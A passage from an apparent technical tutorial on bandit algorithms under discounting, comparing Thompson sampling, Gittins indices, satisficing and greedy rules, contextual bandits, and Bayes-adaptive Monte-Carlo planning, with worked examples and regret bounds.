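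### When the loss is small

If every mistake loses the same amount of reward, the factor of two also applies to discounted regret. This is true in the earlier coin example, where choosing the wrong arm always loses 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the optimal agent earns 0.53 more than always playing safe would, and Thompson sampling earns 0.36 more. Their discounted regrets are 0.47 and 0.64, a ratio of about 1.4.

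A well-informed prior also reduces the loss from exploring too much. If the agent is 99% sure that the single gamble is the bad kind, it accepts on only 1% of draws, and its expected loss falls from 2.25 to 0.10. Guez and colleagues saw the same effect in their mushroom experiment, where Thompson sampling did much better after some free data. They also acknowledge that many myopic rules do well in ordinary bandit problems when γ is close to 1, and that it is still unclear which problems justify the extra work of planning. The tutorial lists time preference among Thompson sampling's limitations, especially when the game may end before the agent could try every arm.

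The other common defence of Thompson sampling is that it takes little computation. For independent arms this is weaker than it used to be, because Edwards computes Gittins indices quickly. In Farias and Gutin's Gaussian experiment, a run of 1,000 steps took 0.01 seconds with Thompson sampling and 0.02 seconds with their optimistic index. The defence is much stronger when arms are correlated or actions have lasting effects, as in the corridor. The index theorem doesn't apply there, and exact planning over beliefs usually takes too much computation. Thompson sampling needs only a draw from the posterior and a way to find the best policy for the sampled world.

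## When is it better to look for a good enough option?

Looking for a good enough option is better when the agent has more options than time to test them. A shopkeeper who insists on finding the best of a thousand advertisements may search for her whole effective horizon, although one of the first ten would probably have done nearly as well. The agent can instead take an acceptable option and stop looking for the best one, which the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing in 1956.

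### An unlimited supply of arms

Russo and Van Roy start with a case simple enough to solve by hand. There are infinitely many arms, and each gives a fixed reward, so one play reveals an arm's payoff exactly. Under the agent's prior, the payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the best available payoff is 1 or negligibly close to it.

A Thompson sampling agent never plays the same arm twice here. Whatever it has found so far, every world it draws from its posterior contains an untried arm that is better. Each new arm pays 1/2 on average, so the agent loses 1/2 at every step, and its discounted regret is

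$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

At γ = 0.99 that is 50. An agent that picked one arm at random and never changed it would do just as well.

Suppose instead that the agent keeps the first arm that pays at least 1−ε. The arm it keeps is equally likely to pay anything between 1−ε and 1, so it loses ε/2 per step on average. A rejected arm pays anything between 0 and 1−ε, so it loses (1+ε)/2, which is 1/2 more. The agent therefore loses ε/2 at every step and an extra 1/2 for each arm it rejects. Each arm passes the test with probability ε, so the agent rejects (1−ε)/ε arms on average, which is less than 1/ε. Leaving out the discount on those early steps can only overstate the loss, so

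$$D_\gamma\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

A lower ε means a longer search, and a higher ε means settling permanently for a worse arm. The combined regret from the two is smallest when they contribute equally, at ε = √(1−γ), where it equals 1/√(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the agent should accept any arm with a mean reward of at least 0.9, and its discounted regret is at most 10.

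The optimal policy is also easy to find, because the arms are independent. The Gittins index of an untried arm is $(1-\sqrt{1-\gamma})/\gamma$. This is the formula given earlier for the optimistic index of an untried advertisement, and it is exact here because one play reveals everything about an arm. The optimal agent keeps playing the first arm whose reward is at least this index.

| γ | Thompson sampling | Keep the first arm within √(1−γ) of the top | Bayes-optimal policy |
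|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 30.7 | 30.7 |

At γ = 0.99 the index is 0.909, so the optimal agent also looks for a good enough arm, and its standard is almost the same as Russo and Van Roy's. But the right standard depends on the horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 that searches until it finds an arm of at least 0.99 has a discounted regret of 25.4, about the same as the 25.5 of the myopic policy, which keeps the first arm above 0.5.

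### Satisficing Thompson sampling

When rewards are noisy, the agent can't be sure whether an arm it has tried is good enough. Russo and Van Roy address this with satisficing Thompson sampling. The designer defines a target action, the one an agent would settle for if it knew the true payoffs, such as the first arm whose average payoff is within ε of the highest. At each step, the agent picks an arm at random, choosing each with its posterior probability of being the target. Ordinary Thompson sampling does the same, with the best arm as the target.

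The agent draws a plausible payoff for each arm it has tried. It then plays the earliest-tried arm whose draw is within ε of the highest possible payoff, or a new arm if none qualifies. It explores less as evidence builds up that one of its arms is good enough.

Russo and Van Roy simulated 250 arms with uniform payoffs over 500 steps, with ε = 0.05, using exact rewards in one version and rewards of 1 or 0 in the other. In both, the satisficing agent's loss per step fell much faster early on than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports the same result with Gaussian arms and with 250 arms whose payoffs depended on 250 shared unknowns. These tests compared the satisficing agent only with Thompson sampling. For independent arms, a comparison with the Gittins index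 would have been more informative because the index gives the true optimum.

In another simulation, the arms are not independent. A website has 400 advertisements, and each one's payoff is the sum of the effects of its known features and an effect specific to that advertisement. Over 50 steps, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per step. A version that ignored the features earned 0.79, and ordinary Thompson sampling, which used the features but kept searching for the best advertisement, earned 0.67.

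### What information costs

Russo and Van Roy also prove a general bound. Write à for the target action and $\mu_{\tilde A}$ for its average payoff. Then

$$D_\gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mu^*(\theta)-\mu_{\tilde A}]}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\; I(\tilde A;\theta)}{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

The first term is the reward lost by settling for less than the best option, added up over the effective horizon. The second is the reward lost while finding the target. The quantity I(Ã;θ) is the mutual information between the target and the true state of the world, which is roughly the number of bits the agent must learn to identify the target. In the many-armed example with ε = 0.1, that is about 4.7 bits. Identifying the best of a million arms takes 20 bits, and with an unlimited supply of arms the number is infinite.

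For a single step, the information ratio Γ is the square of the agent's expected shortfall in reward relative to the target, divided by the number of bits the agent learns about the target in that step. It is low when the agent loses reward only on steps where it learns something useful.

The proof starts from the shortfall at each step, which is by definition the square root of the product of that step's information ratio and the bits it reveals. Over all steps, the agent can learn at most I(Ã;θ) bits about the target. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the information ratios from the bits. The factor 1−γ² appears because the information ratios carry squared discount weights.

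To choose a target, we can set a tolerance ε and, among the targets that lose at most ε on average, take the one that requires the fewest bits of information. Rate–distortion theory deals with the same problem in compression, such as how few bits can describe a photograph if the viewer tolerates a certain amount of error. Russo and Van Roy apply its central definition to decisions. The analogy is imperfect because every bit is equally easy to send down a wire, but a learning agent may lose much more reward discovering some facts than others. The information ratio accounts for that difference.

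The linear bandit shows what this buys. Each action has p known features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with p unknown weights. If there are infinitely many actions, identifying the best one can take infinitely many bits, and earlier bounds based on that number tell us nothing. Russo and Van Roy's target is the action that would be best if someone added a little random noise to the true weights. The agent then has no reason to learn the weights more precisely than the noise. With a bell-curve prior on the weights, the number of bits (in natural-logarithm units) is at most

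$$\frac p2\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where τ grows with the size of the action set and the spread of the prior. With five weights, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 17 bits, however many actions there are. The price Γ is at most p/2 when rewards span a range of 1, and it rises for noisier rewards. The learning term is therefore about p/2 times $\sqrt{\log(1+\tau/\varepsilon^2)/(1-\gamma^2)}$. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) extends this line of analysis to problems in which similar actions have similar payoffs.

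### How tight the bound is

For noisy rewards and an unlimited supply of arms, the learning term depends on δ, the share of arms that are good enough. Leaving out logarithms, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta\,(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Russo and Van Roy also prove a lower bound of the same order that holds for every policy. Their hard case has many ordinary arms, a share δ of slightly better ones, and a few excellent arms that are too rare to find. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, a slightly better arm wins 50% of the time and an ordinary one 48.2%. An agent would need thousands of plays to tell them apart, but its effective horizon is only 1,000 steps.

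The two bounds grow at the same rate, but in this example the lower bound is 2.2 and the upper bound is about 530. The upper bound can even be useless. With uniform payoffs and γ = 0.99, it limits discounted regret to about 74 at the most favourable tolerance, while picking one arm at random and sticking with it has a regret of 50. At γ = 0.999, the bound is about 410, a little below the random pick's regret of 500.

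For uniform payoffs, the bound also grows too fast. With a tolerance of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/3}$, it grows like the effective horizon to the power 2/3, whereas regret in simulations grew only like the square root of the horizon, as in the noiseless example. (The paper prints the tolerance's exponent as 2/3, which doesn't minimise the bound.) Russo and Van Roy leave a proof of the square-root rate as an open problem.

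### The same advice without discounting

Time can also be scarce without discounting. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies T equally weighted steps with at least √T arms. It assumes that the share of arms whose mean payoff is within ε of the maximum is proportional to ε, as it is for uniformly distributed mean payoffs. Under these assumptions, no policy can have Bayesian regret that grows more slowly than √T. A standard UCB rule does much worse when the number of arms, k, is large, because playing every arm once adds regret proportional to k.

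The remedy is to pick about √T arms at random and ignore the rest. If T = 10,000 and payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 100 random arms has an expected payoff of about 0.99, so ignoring the rest loses about 0.01 per step, or 100 in total, which is √T. The agent in the earlier example also tries about the square root of its horizon. At γ = 0.99 its effective horizon is 100 steps, and it tries ten arms on average before it settles.

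Once the agent has its random subset, it barely needs to explore. A greedy rule that plays each arm once and then always plays the one with the highest average so far has regret of order √T, apart from logarithms, when rewards are 1 or 0. This rule can settle on an inferior arm for good, but with many arms near the top, that arm is likely to be nearly as good as the best. Bayati and colleagues prove that, for these rewards, an arm close enough to the top has at least a 20% chance that its average never falls below the standard. With ten such arms, the chance that all of them fall below it is at most about 10%.

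In a sequential version, the agent stays with an arm until its average reward drops below a fixed level, then moves on to a new one. This adapts the rule of keeping the first good enough arm to noisy rewards.

For Gaussian rewards, they prove only the slower rate of $T^{2/3}$. But in their simulations with Gaussian rewards, the greedy rule on a random subset beat every UCB and Thompson sampling variant they tried. In a test on a letter-recognition dataset, the greedy rule did well with 300 arms and much worse with eight.

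In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) show that a randomised relative of the greedy rule keeps the √T rate. They also find that playing every arm once is wasteful when the agent has some prior knowledge of each arm. In their simulations with many arms, greedy rules that started with this knowledge, even if noisy, beat Thompson sampling and UCB.

Whether it is better to look for a good enough option depends on how common good arms are. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) shows that if A of K arms are equally best, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee is of order $\frac{K-A}{\sqrt{KA}}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 arms, that is about 32√T if one arm is best and 2.8√T if 100 are. The paper also shows that no single policy can be near-optimal across many different values of A, so an agent that doesn't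 know how common good arms are will incur extra regret for some of those values.

Accepting an occasional wrong choice can also be worthwhile when there are only a few arms. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a greedy rule that starts each arm with some imaginary successes and trials. Adding more of them makes the agent slower to give up on an arm. As the number added grows, the chance of settling on a wrong arm falls exponentially, while the loss from testing inferior arms rises. For a fixed T, the best number leaves some chance of a permanent mistake, as does the best stopping point in the coin example. In simulations, the tuned rule matched or beat Thompson sampling, the optimistic Gittins index and information-directed sampling.

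### Choosing the target

The designer has to choose the target for satisficing Thompson sampling, and the bound doesn't show which choice earns the most reward. The many-armed example shows how much reward a bad choice can lose.

A separate line of work takes the threshold for "good enough" as given. It measures satisficing regret, which adds up how far each chosen arm's average payoff falls below the threshold, weighting every step equally. If some arm exceeds the threshold, this total can stay below a constant however many steps there are. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, extend the result to agents with limited budgets, such as a shop with a fixed stock. If the threshold can't be reached, their method still has nearly the ordinary regret guarantee of the algorithm it builds on. But Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even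 a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that if payoffs can change even once at an unknown time, satisficing regret must in general grow like log T.

A threshold can keep total satisficing regret constant and still suit a discounting agent poorly. In the many-armed example, holding out for 0.99 gives a satisficing regret of about 49 however long the game lasts, but at γ = 0.99 the same rule has nearly three times the discounted regret of the best policy.

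A threshold that no arm can meet is worse still. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule that multiplies each arm's surplus or shortfall against the threshold by that arm's share of past plays. When every arm falls short, the arms with the fewest plays score highest, so the agent never stops switching. Adjusting the threshold to fit the evidence reduced regret in their simulations.

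Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work out its own target. At every step it looks for the target that minimises

$$\text{bits needed}\;+\;b\times\text{expected squared shortfall},$$

and then plays each arm with the probability that it is that target. The designer sets only b. A small b makes the agent choose almost at random, and a very large b turns it back into Thompson sampling. For discounted regret, their theorem uses b = (1+γ)/((1−γ)Γ), which is roughly twice the effective horizon divided by the price of a bit, so a more patient agent aims higher. With that b, they prove a bound like Russo and Van Roy's that holds against every possible target at once.

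In the experiments, the method with some values of b found the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. But the experiments tried a range of values of b and measured undiscounted regret, averaged over ten runs, so they don't show how well the recommended b works for an agent that discounts future reward.

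## What changes when each decision comes with its own context?

So far the agent has faced the same choice at every step. In a contextual bandit, the choice changes with each new customer.

Contexts change the value of exploring in two opposite ways. A result from one context may be useful only when that context comes back, which makes a trial worth less. But when contexts vary, an uncertain arm sometimes already looks best, so the agent can learn about it without giving up any expected reward.

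### A context that comes back one time in ten

The earlier one-trial example shows the first effect. A safe arm gives a reward of s, and a new arm gives either 1 every time, with probability p, or 0 every time. Suppose that the new arm's quality is independent across contexts, so trying it on one type of customer reveals nothing about the other types. The present context recurs at each later step with probability q.

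A trial gives up s − p in expected reward now. With probability p the new arm is good, and the agent then gains 1 − s on every later visit of this context. Later visits have a total expected weight of qγ/(1−γ), so the trial is worth making when

$$p\,(1-s)\,\frac{q\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;s-p .$$

With p = 0.1, s = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the right side is 0.5. The left side depends on q:

| Chance that the context recurs (q) | Expected later gain | Effective horizon within the context | Worth trying? |
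|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 50.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 20.8 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 10.9 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.0 | No |

The third column is 1 + qγ/(1−γ), the present visit plus the discounted weight of later visits. Within each context, the agent should behave like an agent without contexts that has this effective horizon. In the original example, the agent switched to trying the arm when its horizon passed 13.5 steps. Here, that happens when q passes about 0.13.

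The same thing happens when one trial isn't enough to reveal an arm's value. If a safe advertisement sells to 80% of customers and γ = 0.99, an untried advertisement with a uniform prior has an index of 0.870 and is worth showing. With ten equally common types of customer whose responses are unrelated, its index for each type is below 0.77, so the shopkeeper should never show it.

An agent that minimises undiscounted regret would still try the new arm in every context that keeps coming back. As before, the gain from the trial makes up for its initial loss by the 14th visit, whether that visit comes at step 14 or, for a context with q = 0.01, around step 1,300. Contexts therefore widen the gap between the two objectives, because the discounting agent may never explore in a rare context.

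### When a result is useful in other contexts

Information that carries over between contexts reverses the dilution. Suppose there are ten equally common types of customer, and two of them always respond the same way to a new advertisement. A trial with either type is then useful for both, so q is in effect 0.2, and the trial is worth making. If all ten types respond the same way, q is 1 and the contexts make no difference.

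Much weaker links between types can be enough to make the first trial worthwhile. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 6% chance that the new arm has the same quality for all ten types, and that otherwise each type's quality is independent. If the first trial succeeds, the probability that the arm is also good for any particular other type rises from 10% to 15%. It is then worth trying the arm once with each of the other nine types. These follow-up trials add 0.13 to the value of the first one, bringing it to 0.53, just above the 0.50 that the agent gives up by making it.

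Sharing matters even more when no context repeats exactly, as with customers described by a dozen measurements. Here q is zero, and without some link between contexts, one customer's result would teach us nothing about the next. The usual link is a linear model like the one described earlier, with unknown weights on the customer's features, so every result gives noisy information about the same weights.

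### When the contexts do the exploring

If all ten types agree but the safe arm pays only 0.05 for one of them, a myopic agent tries the new arm on the first customer of that type, because its expected reward of 0.1 is higher. The agent then learns the answer for everyone.

An agent that plans ahead should wait for that customer too. Trying the new arm on an ordinary customer loses 0.5 in expected reward. Waiting delays the answer by nine ordinary customers on average, at an expected loss of 0.04 each. When that customer comes, trying the arm without knowing the answer loses another 0.045 compared with already knowing it. The total is at most 0.405, and discounting only reduces it, so the myopic policy is optimal at every γ. Without that type of customer, an agent with γ = 0.99 should try the new arm immediately, despite the expected loss of 0.5.

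Michael Woodroofe (1979), in *A One-Armed Bandit Problem with a Concomitant Variable*, was the first to study this effect under discounting. In his model, a known arm pays 0 and an uncertain arm pays

$$r_t=x_t-\theta+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the context (statisticians call it a covariate), $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and θ is an unknown number on which the agent has a prior. An agent that knew θ would play the uncertain arm whenever $x_t$ was above it. The myopic agent does the same with its current estimate of θ.

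Woodroofe found that the myopic policy is asymptotically optimal as γ approaches 1. He also found that an approximate solution is simpler with the context than without it, and that the exact value of γ matters less than in earlier work. He called some of his results "mildly surprising". Sarkar (1991) proved the asymptotic optimality result for a more general model in *One-Armed Bandit Problems with Covariates*.

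For example, suppose the prior puts θ between −1 and 1, and the contexts follow a standard normal distribution. About 16% of customers have $x_t$ above 1, and for them the uncertain arm is better whatever θ is. The myopic agent therefore plays that arm on at least that share of steps. Each time, $x_t-r_t$ gives a noisy measurement of θ that is equally precise for every customer, so the error in the agent's estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$.

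An error of size e in the estimate of θ leads to a wrong choice only when $x_t$ falls between the estimate and θ. The probability of that is proportional to e, and the loss is then at most e. The expected loss at step t is proportional to e², which shrinks like 1/t, so the total over T steps grows like log T. With θ = 0 and a noise variance of 1, the myopic agent loses roughly 4 over 10,000 steps, out of about 4,000 that an agent who knew θ would earn. Deliberate exploration would add little, because the myopic agent already plays the uncertain arm about half the time.

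If x did not vary, the myopic agent could permanently abandon the uncertain arm after a bad start, like the agent with the coin.

### Myopic rules under a worst-case criterion

The argument relies on customers for whom the choice is obvious in advance. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009), in *Woodroofe's one-armed bandit problem revisited*, point out that Woodroofe and Sarkar assumed there would be such customers, by limiting θ to an interval and letting the context fall outside it. Goldenshluger and Zeevi dropped this assumption and instead judged a policy by its worst-case regret over a class of problems, counting n steps equally. They could not prove that the myopic rule achieves the best growth rate of regret, and in their simulations it did worst.

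One of those simulations shows how it can fail. The context is 1 or −1 with equal probability, θ is 0, and the noise variance is 1. After the first play, the estimate of θ has a standard normal error, so it is above 1 with probability 16%. The agent then believes that the uncertain arm loses money on every customer, so it never plays that arm again and loses half a unit per step on average. Over 5,000 steps, this mistake adds about 400 to expected regret. A Bayesian whose prior rules out values of θ above 1 can't make this mistake.

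Goldenshluger and Zeevi proposed two ways to fix the rule. The "nearly myopic" policy plays the uncertain arm when $x_t$ is above the estimate minus a margin. The margin shrinks as the arm is played more, much as in a UCB rule. The other policy is myopic except at sparse, scheduled times when it is forced to play the uncertain arm, as in Robbins's rule.

How fast regret must grow depends on how often customers fall close to the dividing line. Suppose the probability that $x_t$ lies within a small distance z of θ is at most proportional to $z^\alpha$. The loss at step t is then about $t^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$, by the same reasoning as before, and the total behaves as follows:

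| Customers near the line | Total regret over n steps |
|---|---|
| Rare (α above 1) | Stays bounded |
| Ordinary (α = 1, as with a smooth spread) | Grows like log n |
| Common (α below 1) | Grows like $n^{(1-\alpha)/2}$ |

Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved matching lower bounds for the second and third rows, but the bound for the second row covers only policies that set a cut-off for $x_t$. The nearly myopic policy achieves the first row, and the scheduled policy achieves the other two. Goldenshluger and Zeevi did not find a policy that achieves all three.

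Neither repair accounts for a discount factor. In the simulations, the schedule forced the agent to play the uncertain arm on 24 of the first 33 steps. With contexts spread evenly between −1 and 1 and θ = 0, a forced play earns nothing on average. An agent with γ = 0.97 would therefore give up most of its reward to guarantee a result that matters thousands of steps later.

### More than one uncertain arm

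Later work studies when a greedy rule can rely on its contexts for exploration in wider classes of problems, usually with undiscounted regret as the measure. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers linear rewards with separate unknown weights for each arm. It proves that with two arms, a greedy rule's regret grows at the best possible rate, log T, if the contexts satisfy a condition called covariate diversity. This condition requires that however a weighted sum of features divides customers in two, the customers on each side still vary in every direction. Whatever the agent currently believes, the customers it sends to each arm will then be varied enough to correct its estimates.

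This condition is demanding. It fails if one feature is the same for everybody, but a modeller needs such a feature to allow for one arm being better for everyone. An early run of bad luck can then make an arm look worse for every customer, and the greedy agent stops choosing it. For such cases, Bastani and colleagues propose a rule that starts greedy, keeps testing whether its estimates are improving at the proper rate, and begins to explore only if they aren't.

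*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that in linear problems with diverse contexts, the greedy rule almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate that any algorithm can achieve on the same problem. If the contexts lack diversity, no policy can improve on the best performance achievable without contexts, according to *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*.

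Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found that in problems with a finite number of possible worlds, a greedy agent can get stuck if and only if there is a decoy. A decoy is a false picture of the world in which an inferior policy would be the best one and would earn exactly what it really earns in each context. Following that policy therefore never produces evidence against the picture. The recurring-context example has a decoy because, if the new arm is good, an agent that believes it is bad avoids it and sees exactly the rewards it expects.

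Without a decoy, the greedy agent's regret grows only like log T. If there is a decoy, then for at least some starting data the agent gets stuck with positive, though possibly very small, probability. Linear problems with varied enough contexts have no decoy. Problems where we assume only that similar contexts have similar payoffs almost always have one. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy rules seem to need both diverse contexts and a model with a few shared parameters to succeed.

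The experimental results are mixed too. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them. Slivkins and colleagues cite the same line of experiments as evidence that some settings need exploration and others don't.

### Why the Gittins index fails here

When the choice is between one uncertain arm and one known arm, an index still exists. In *One-armed bandit process with a covariate*, Liang, Wang and Yi (2013) include the current context in the agent's state along with its beliefs. The agent should play the uncertain arm when the known arm's reward is below a critical value that depends on the context and beliefs. They also show that the myopic policy is not optimal in general. With two steps left, the critical value can be higher than the uncertain arm's expected reward,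 and if the known arm's reward lies between them, the myopic agent wrongly chooses the known arm. Woodroofe's result applies in the limit as γ approaches 1, so it doesn't settle what happens at γ = 0.9.

The Gittins index theorem no longer applies when several arms are uncertain. Arms often share unknown weights, so they are not independent. The context also changes regardless of what the agent does, so the arms are restless.

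Changing contexts can make the index rule choose the wrong arm even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with half of the customers and 0 with the rest, arm B gives 0.4 with everyone, and the agent knows all this. At γ = 0.9, when A would give 0 with the current customer, its index is still 0.45, because the calculation assumes that the agent can reach the good customers only by continuing to play A. B's index is 0.4, so the index rule plays A and gets 0. But the next customer will come whichever arm the agent plays, so the agent should play B and get 0.4.

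### A stream that splits into separate problems

One useful kind of contextual problem has an exact solution. Zhao and Frazier (2014), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation in the Information Filtering Problem*, modelled a system that filters a stream of new scientific papers for one reader. Each paper belongs to one of k categories, and category x makes up a share $p_x$ of the stream. The system sees the category and either forwards the paper or discards it. Forwarding a paper subtracts c from the reward, for the reader's time, and adds 1 if the reader finds it relevant. The system gets no feedback on papers it discards. After each paper, the reader stays with probability γ and otherwise leaves for good.

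The reader's interest in each category is independent of the others under the prior. The total reward is a sum over categories, feedback on one says nothing about the rest, and forwarding a paper doesn't affect what arrives next. So the best overall policy is to treat each category as its own problem, with one uncertain arm and a safe arm that pays c. The discount factor for category x is

$$\gamma_x=\frac{p_x\gamma}{p_x\gamma+1-\gamma},$$

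which gives the same weight on later visits, $p_x\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, as in the recurring-context example.

The system should forward papers from a category as long as their expected relevance is above a threshold. The threshold starts below c, because feedback is valuable, and rises towards c as feedback accumulates. Once the system discards one paper from a category, it should discard all later ones, so it can permanently reject a category that the reader would have liked.

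In simulations with one category, a UCB rule with a carefully tuned quantile did almost as well as the optimal policy. The gap widened with 21 categories, where a reader would see on average 19 papers in each of 20 categories and 199 in the other. The categories need different amounts of exploration, which a UCB rule can't provide with one quantile for all of them.

Zhao and Frazier also replayed browsing records from 2009 and 2010 on arXiv, the online repository of scientific papers. They estimated the priors from one group of users and tested the policies on another. The optimal policy earned substantially more than the myopic one, except when the cost of forwarding was close to 0 or 1. The data partly violated the assumption that interests in different categories are independent, but the results were close to the model's predictions.

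This split fails, though, when the system can forward only a limited number of papers at each visit, a case Zhao and Frazier study in a follow-up, *A Markov Decision Process Analysis of the Cold Start Problem* (2014). Forwarding a paper from one category then takes a place from another, and the computation needed to find the exact optimum grows exponentially with the number of categories. They instead apply a penalty for each place used, which separates the categories again but gives only an upper bound on the optimal value and a heuristic for ranking papers.

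### What contextual regret bounds leave out

Most theory on contextual bandits measures regret over T equally weighted steps. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) study a standard version of the problem. At each step, an adversary who has seen the whole history chooses d known features for each arm, and one unknown set of d weights applies to all arms. Agrawal and Goyal prove that with high probability, Thompson sampling has regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt T$.

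This bound gives strong protection against unforeseen sequences of customers but, like the bounds without contexts, is of little use for the first few dozen steps. With ten features, it exceeds the trivial limit of T until about step 140,000, even if the hidden constant is 1 and only the main logarithmic term counts.

The guarantee also applies to a modified algorithm that explores more than ordinary Thompson sampling. It draws its weights from a distribution wider than the usual posterior by a factor of $\sqrt{9d\ln(t/\delta)}$, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With ten features and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 24 at step 33, so early choices are close to random. An agent with γ = 0.97 would have little time left to benefit from that exploration.

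Regret bounds improve when contexts arrive at random. Bastani and colleagues cite a rule whose regret is then of order $d^3\log T$. Slivkins and colleagues prove a bound for the greedy rule that includes the probability of the rarest context, because a rare context takes longer to learn about. But both bounds describe how undiscounted regret grows, and in undiscounted regret every recurring context eventually matters.

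A discounting agent needs to know how often its current context, or one that shares information with it, will recur before discounting makes further reward negligible. In the example at the start of this section, this frequency is why the agent explores with a type that makes up a fifth of the customers but not with one that makes up a tenth. A bound that holds for every sequence of contexts does not include this frequency.

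Zhao and Frazier also prefer Bayes-optimal design when data are scarce, because constant factors then matter as much as growth rates. They think it is reasonable to require a prior for a service like theirs, which can estimate one from its records of earlier readers.

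## How does Bayes-adaptive planning look ahead, and what does it gain?

Before each decision, a Bayes-adaptive planner simulates many possible futures, including what the agent would learn in each one, and then takes the action with the highest average discounted return. It can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy where the Gittins index fails, such as in contextual bandits with several uncertain arms, but this takes a lot of computation. In the experiments used to argue for it under discounting, the planner collected more reward than Thompson sampling did from the same beliefs, largely because it avoided gambles that Thompson sampling took.

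### Histories as states

In most of the examples so far, only the agent's beliefs changed from step to step. In the corridor, its position also changed, and in a contextual bandit, the context changes too. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process covers all these cases. J. J. Martin set out the idea in a 1967 book, and Michael Duff developed it in a 2002 doctoral thesis.

The states of this process are whole histories. A history h lists everything the agent has seen and done, which is enough to work out its posterior. Write $P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ if θ is the true world. (In a bandit, s′ includes the result of the pull.) The agent doesn't know θ, so it averages over its posterior:

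$$P(has'\mid h,a)=\int P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\;p(\theta\mid h)\,d\theta .$$

Here s is the last state in h, and has′ is the history h followed by action a and new state s′. For an untried advertisement with a uniform prior, the integral gives a sale probability of 1/2, and after one sale it gives 2/3, as before.

As with the belief states described earlier, this process is fully known, and solving it gives the Bayes-optimal policy. On average over the prior, that policy can't earn more than an agent who knew θ from the start.

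Looking ahead is difficult because there are so many possible histories. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that in a world with S states, all reachable from one another, the agent can reach as many as $S^t$ combinations of state and belief after t steps. With five states, that is about 30 billion after 15 steps. An agent with γ = 0.97 has to look 100 steps ahead to cover 95% of the total discount weight.

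An older remedy, sparse sampling, draws a few random next states for each action instead of listing them all. The work no longer depends on the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. With two actions and five draws for each, looking 15 steps ahead takes 10¹⁵ simulated outcomes.

### The search, step by step

In 2012, Guez, Silver and Dayan, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, proposed a cheaper search, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP). It adapts Monte-Carlo tree search, a method known from computer Go that spends most of its simulations on lines of play that look promising. The tree starts from the agent's present history and branches into longer ones. For each history h and action a in the tree, the planner keeps a count N(h,a) of the simulations that took that action there, and the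 average discounted return Q(h,a) that followed. One simulation goes like this:

1. Draw one possible world θ from the agent's current posterior.
2. Starting from the present history, choose the action with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$
where N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h and c is a constant. Draw the next state from θ, move to the longer history, and repeat.
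3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it. Then continue with a simple default policy, still in world θ, until further rewards carry negligible weight. This last stretch is the rollout.
4. Add up the discounted reward that followed each action on the path through the tree, and update the averages and counts.

The planner then discards θ, draws another world and starts again. When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the action at the top of the tree with the highest average. After seeing the real result, it updates its posterior and plans again.

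The second step uses the kind of confidence rule that makes a real agent explore too much. The rule does less harm in the tree, because a bad simulated choice wastes computing time but loses no reward. The bonus only affects which futures receive more simulations, and the real decision depends only on the averages. Those averages include the bad simulated choices, so they understate an action's value at first, but the error shrinks as more simulations follow the better branches. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed purely to gather information would in theory suit planning better, since a planner gains nothing from high rewards during simulation, but they point to the confidence rule's excellent record in practice.

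The rollout policy matters when simulations are few. BAMCP learns a rough value for each action from the agent's real experience. In the 2012 experiments, rollouts took a random action half the time and otherwise the action with the highest learned value. This adds negligible computation and steers rollouts towards places where the agent has already found reward.

### Why one draw at the top is enough

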